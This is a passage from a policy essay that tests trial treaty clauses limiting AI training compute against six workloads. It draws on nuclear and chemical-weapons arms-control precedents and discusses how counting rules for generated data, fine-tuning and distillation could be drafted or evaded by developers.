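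Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. That is a strong argument for using computation to decide which runs need permission, but it doesn't show that 10²⁴ FLOP is the right threshold. Their draft partly makes up for this by providing for tests of models trained in the monitored range and letting the technical body pause a run that shows worrying abilities. Models trained with less than 10²² FLOP would get neither check, so the lowest threshold needs the most frequent review.

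### The case against nuclear analogies

Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that businesses and individuals use every day. Critics cited in Hatz's review add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes faster than institutions can respond.

Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy between nuclear technology and AI don't depend on the two being alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, warnings about plans that failed, and evidence that governments have seriously considered radical proposals. Even finding that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is useful.

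That reply is convincing for those uses, but Hatz contrasts them with direct policy transfer, which requires close similarity. A drafter who borrows a treaty clause is making a direct transfer, so the differences count against each technique unless the drafter can change the wording to deal with them.

Some of the differences are manageable. Companies own most AI chips, whereas governments owned the bombers that SALT II limited. But the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers factories that companies own. The United States passed a law in 1998 to apply that convention to its own industry, and a government could do the same for an AI treaty. Hatz cites Baker (2023), who argues that verifying AI rules could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

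Better drafting can't create a shared belief that the technology is dangerous. The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear weapon does, and AI has had no comparable event. Scher lists this among the main differences between AI and the precedents, along with the size of the industry. The market for the ozone-depleting chemicals that governments agreed in 1987 to phase out was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth about $4 trillion in August 2025. These figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough that governments would clearly be giving up much more by restricting AI.

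Scher also sees one difference that could make restraint easier. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would also threaten the country that built it. This gives a government a reason to sign a treaty only if it believes the danger is real.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model because using several would fragment a short argument, though it grants that chemical weapons treaties also offer insights. That choice is reasonable in an essay meant to convey what is at stake, but a treaty drafter has less reason to make it. The bomber treaties covered large objects that governments owned and could count. The chemical convention is much closer to the problem of AI training because it covers reactions inside private factories that mostly do harmless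 work.

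## A trial treaty definition of regulated training, tested on six workloads

Drafting techniques that work separately can conflict in the same treaty. The six clauses below combine the techniques that carry over to AI training. They are only an illustration. No government or research group has proposed them, and a real treaty would need far more detail. The limits come from the MIRI draft, where Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They add that a real agreement might leave such details out of its main text, much as the NPT left inspection details to separate agreements between each state and the IAEA.

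### The trial clauses

1. Training: "Training is any computation, by whatever method, that changes a model's weights so as to improve its performance." This follows the Chemical Weapons Convention's definitions of production and precursor.
2. Generating and serving: "Generating is running a model to produce outputs for use in training. Serving is running a model with fixed weights for any other purpose." The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly separates producing a chemical from processing and consuming it.
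3. Limits: "A new model's total may not exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total for post-training may not exceed 10²³. The owner must declare training that takes a total above 10²² at least 14 days before it starts. Totals include all training and generating for the model and for any model whose weights it uses, but no work from before the treaty. Post-training is any training of a model from before the treaty, and any training outside the plan in a new model's first declaration." The Chemical Weapons Convention has graded quantities too, and caps each state's total holdings of Schedule 1 chemicals. The exemption for earlier work resembles SALT II's treatment of the Tupolev-142.
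4. Presumption: "All computation at a site with more capacity than 16 H100s counts as training unless the owner shows otherwise, by a built-in difference that prevents large-scale training or by records that inspectors can test. The technical body decides within 30 days and gives reasons." This combines START's presumption about large bombers with SALT II's functionally related observable differences.
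5. Permitted purposes: "The technical body may authorise training above a limit for a purpose listed in the annex, as long as the type of data and the amount of computation are consistent with that purpose." The source is the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion.
6. Annex: "The limits, counting rules and permitted purposes form an annex. A change takes effect 60 days after the technical body proposes it, unless a third of the parties object. In an emergency, the head of that body may lower a limit at once for 90 days." The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules are the model, apart from the emergency power, which comes from the MIRI draft.

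Under the training clause, adding an adapter (a small set of new weights trained while the original weights stay frozen) counts as training. Compressing a model counts only if doing so also improves it.

Fourteen days' notice gives inspectors little time to prepare. But Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically become certain that a model will pass a threshold only one to three weeks before its final pre-training begins, so a longer period would often delay runs that were ready to start.

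### Results for the six workloads

Every workload uses a model with 100 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. The serving, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning workloads start from a model that its owner trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the treaty. The others create a new model.

| Workload | FLOP | Result | What decides it |
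|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²⁴ | Banned | The 10²⁴ limit |
| 2. Serving 10 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁴ | Allowed if the owner has good evidence | The presumption |
| 3. Reinforcement learning that generates 400 billion tokens and updates on 100 billion | 8 × 10²² + 6 × 10²² = 1.4 × 10²³ | Banned | Counting generated text |
| 4. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | Allowed without a declaration | The 10²² threshold |
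| 5. Three pre-training stages | 3 × 4 × 10²³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Adding up the stages |
| 6. Training on 1 trillion tokens written by a 500-billion-parameter model | 6 × 10²³ + 10²⁴ = 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Counting generated text |

### Pre-training and serving

The pre-training run is the easiest case because it is at nine times the limit. Only the permitted-purposes clause could exempt it, and 15 trillion tokens of general text don't fit any narrow purpose. The limit would ban the run even if poor data made the finished model weaker than a lawful one. A limit on capability would avoid this mistake, but inspectors couldn't apply it before training.

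Serving 10 trillion tokens takes twice as many operations as the training limit allows. The training clause exempts this work because the weights don't change, but the presumption requires the owner to prove that they don't. The owner could show request logs and let inspectors rerun a sample of the answers.

A hospital's chat service might be unable to share its logs for privacy reasons, but it could still rebut the presumption with slow links between groups of chips. Alternatively, an annex change could let owners keep only hashes of the conversations and a small sample for inspection. This would protect patients but make it harder to investigate a suspicious gap.

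The presumption can also miss hidden training. If serving took up nearly the whole site, the 5.9% of capacity that might escape even the tightest power monitoring would be about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to exceed the post-training limit.

### Counting the text that a model generates

The reinforcement learning run is legal if only weight updates count, because they take 6 × 10²² FLOP and the post-training limit is 10²³. Generating the answers takes another 8 × 10²² FLOP, which puts the run over the limit. To comply with the trial clauses, the developer could generate at most 200 billion tokens, two for each one it trains on.

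The trial clauses count both data generation and updates because a rule that counts only updates can miss nearly all the computation. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on it, or about 0.2% of the total.

Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly updates the weights or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating answers during reinforcement learning meets this test because the latest version of the model produces them. The European Commission (2025) would also count this computation.

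Scoring the answers can also add to the total. If a second model of the same size reads all 400 billion tokens to grade the answers, it uses another 8 × 10²² FLOP, raising the total to 2.2 × 10²³. The trial clauses would count this compute because the grades are outputs for use in training. An automatic check of mathematical answers would add almost nothing.

The counting rule matters less for runs far above the limit. According to Erben and colleagues, about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's computation went to post-training, which comes to roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If updates made up the same share of post-training as in the trial workload, they would take about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP and exceed the limit on their own.

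The case is harder if the developer later trains on conversations from the serving workload. Suppose it picks 100 billion of the 10 trillion tokens. Counting discarded samples, as the European Commission does, would add all 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for serving, 20 times the post-training limit, even though the developer would have generated those answers for customers anyway.

Counting only the reused conversations would add 2 × 10²² FLOP to the 6 × 10²² for the updates, for a legal total of 8 × 10²². This is fairer, but a developer could exploit it by having a friendly customer request the training data. The annex could prevent this by counting everything that the developer, or anyone it pays, asks the model to write. Inspectors would then need to know who the customers are, which companies and their users would dislike.

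The post-training limit would also stop some safety research. An evaluator might want to do this same reinforcement learning run to find out how dangerous a model could become, and Scher and colleagues include safety evaluations among the activities their technical body could exempt. Checking type and quantity wouldn't help much to distinguish such a test from a forbidden upgrade, because both need about the same amount of computation and much the same data. The annex would need a further condition, such as doing the work at a site that inspectors control and erasing the new weights before anyone can remove them.

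### Small runs that add up

The fine-tuning run takes 1/1,500 of the computation that went into the original model. At full speed, 16 H100s could finish the run in 4.4 days. Exempting such runs spares most companies that adapt models for their own use, but it also leaves some real improvements unregulated. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which fine-tuning raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute.

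Lowering the declaration threshold to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP would cover this run, and the annex procedure would make the change easy. But inspectors would have many more declarations to read, and a developer could avoid declaring the run by stopping at 8 billion tokens.

Repeated fine-tuning has the opposite problem, because totals carry over from one version to the next. If a company fine-tuned its model this way every month, it would have to declare the second run, and the 17th would push the total over the post-training limit. This would happen even if each run only taught the model recent news.

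The one-third rule in the European Commission's *General FAQ* is much looser. Another company could use up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify this model, 500 times the compute used in the fine-tuning run, before becoming the model's provider.

The annex could instead count only the past 12 months of post-training. Monthly updates totaling 7.2 × 10²² FLOP a year would then be legal, but a developer could add almost 10²³ FLOP every year indefinitely. Either rule would count each customer's fine-tuned copy separately, unless someone later merged the copies into one model.

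Each of the three pre-training stages is well below the limit, so totals have to carry over from one stage to the next. The MIRI draft's lower limit for post-training might stop the later stages. However, Scher and colleagues define pre-training as the initial optimisation of a model before anyone adapts it to particular tasks, so a developer could argue that all three stages count as pre-training.

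The trial clauses avoid that argument by relying on the owner's first declaration. If the owner declares all three stages, the planned total is too high and inspectors refuse the run. If the owner declares only one stage, the next counts as post-training and uses four times the post-training limit. An honest developer who discovers that a model needs more data can add only 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of the original stage. Changing the annex could let owners revise their plans during pre-training, but each revision would require another inspection.

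The three stages together exceed the limit by only 20%, so whether the run is legal can also depend on the method of measurement. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's parameters, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If 1.2 × 10²⁴ is the higher estimate for this run, the lower one might be 8.6 × 10²³, which is under the limit.

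They recommend using the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two estimates. Here it is 1.01 × 10²⁴, barely over the limit. They would also let companies leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking if these make up less than 20% of the total. Leaving out nearly that much could reduce the reported figure to about 9.6 × 10²³.

A ban should instead use the higher estimate and leave nothing out, although it will sometimes stop a developer whose true total is legal.

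A developer might also train three models side by side and combine them. The trial clauses add up all the computation, as the European Commission does. Erben and colleagues would do the same for merged models that share no earlier training. But when a developer builds a new model from several existing ones that each handle different inputs, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest, which would reduce the total here to 4 × 10²³ FLOP. They acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide computation. Adding everything up prevents that, but it overstates what the combined model can do, because merging usually brings diminishing returns.

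### Learning from a larger model

In the last workload, a new model (the student) learns from text written by a larger one (the teacher). If the teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens, there are three plausible totals:

| What counts | Total FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 6 × 10²³ | Allowed after a declaration |
| The student's training and the teacher's writing | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
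| Both of these and the teacher's training | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | Banned |

The trial clauses count the compute a teacher model uses to write a student's training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Counting the teacher's training would ban every new model, however small, that learned from even one page of the teacher's text, but leaving it out lets a student acquire some abilities that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to create. An amendment could set a lower limit for students of very large teachers, but inspectors would have to trace which model wrote the training data.

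Counting the computation used to write training data can also treat identical models differently. If an unrelated company has already published the same trillion tokens, the student's total is 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the run is legal. Erben and colleagues object to distinguishing between companies that generate their own data and those that get it elsewhere, and recommend excluding all reusable synthetic data from the count. The objection is fair, but their solution would let a developer use any amount of computation to write training data.

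The European Commission exempts synthetic data only if it is publicly accessible, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. In a treaty, that rule would let a developer exempt its own synthetic data by publishing it before training on it. The annex should therefore exempt public synthetic data only if the developer had no part in making it. Enforcing this would require evidence of who made each dataset, which becomes harder to find as copies spread.

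The form of the teacher's output can also matter. Besides producing new text, a teacher can process existing text and output the probability of every possible next token. Developers call these probabilities soft labels. Producing them for a trillion tokens also takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count the computation for soft labels but not for reusable text, because they consider soft labels harder to use for other models. That reason is weak if the teacher and text stay the same, since several students could then learn from the same labels. The trial clauses count both forms as generating.

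### The cost of changing the rules

Most of these repairs would change only the annex, so they could take effect in 60 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure, but its parties have rarely used it. The OPCW's current text lists only three sets of changes, from 1999, 2005 and 2020. An AI treaty might need that many in its first few years, and each would require technical staff to test the new rule and governments to check how it would affect their own companies.

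A sudden advance might leave less than 60 days to respond. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. After another advance of that size, a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what took 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP before, which is close to the size of the banned pre-training run. The emergency power would let the technical body lower the limit immediately, and the 90-day emergency period would leave time for the ordinary procedure.

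Governments may still refuse to let counting rules change so easily. If a state joined while only weight updates counted, a change in the annex could make its companies' reinforcement learning illegal two months later. The state might insist on putting the rule about generated text in the main treaty, which is much harder to amend. But new training methods are most likely to make that rule obsolete. If the treaty copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for amending its main articles, one negative vote could keep an outdated rule in force.
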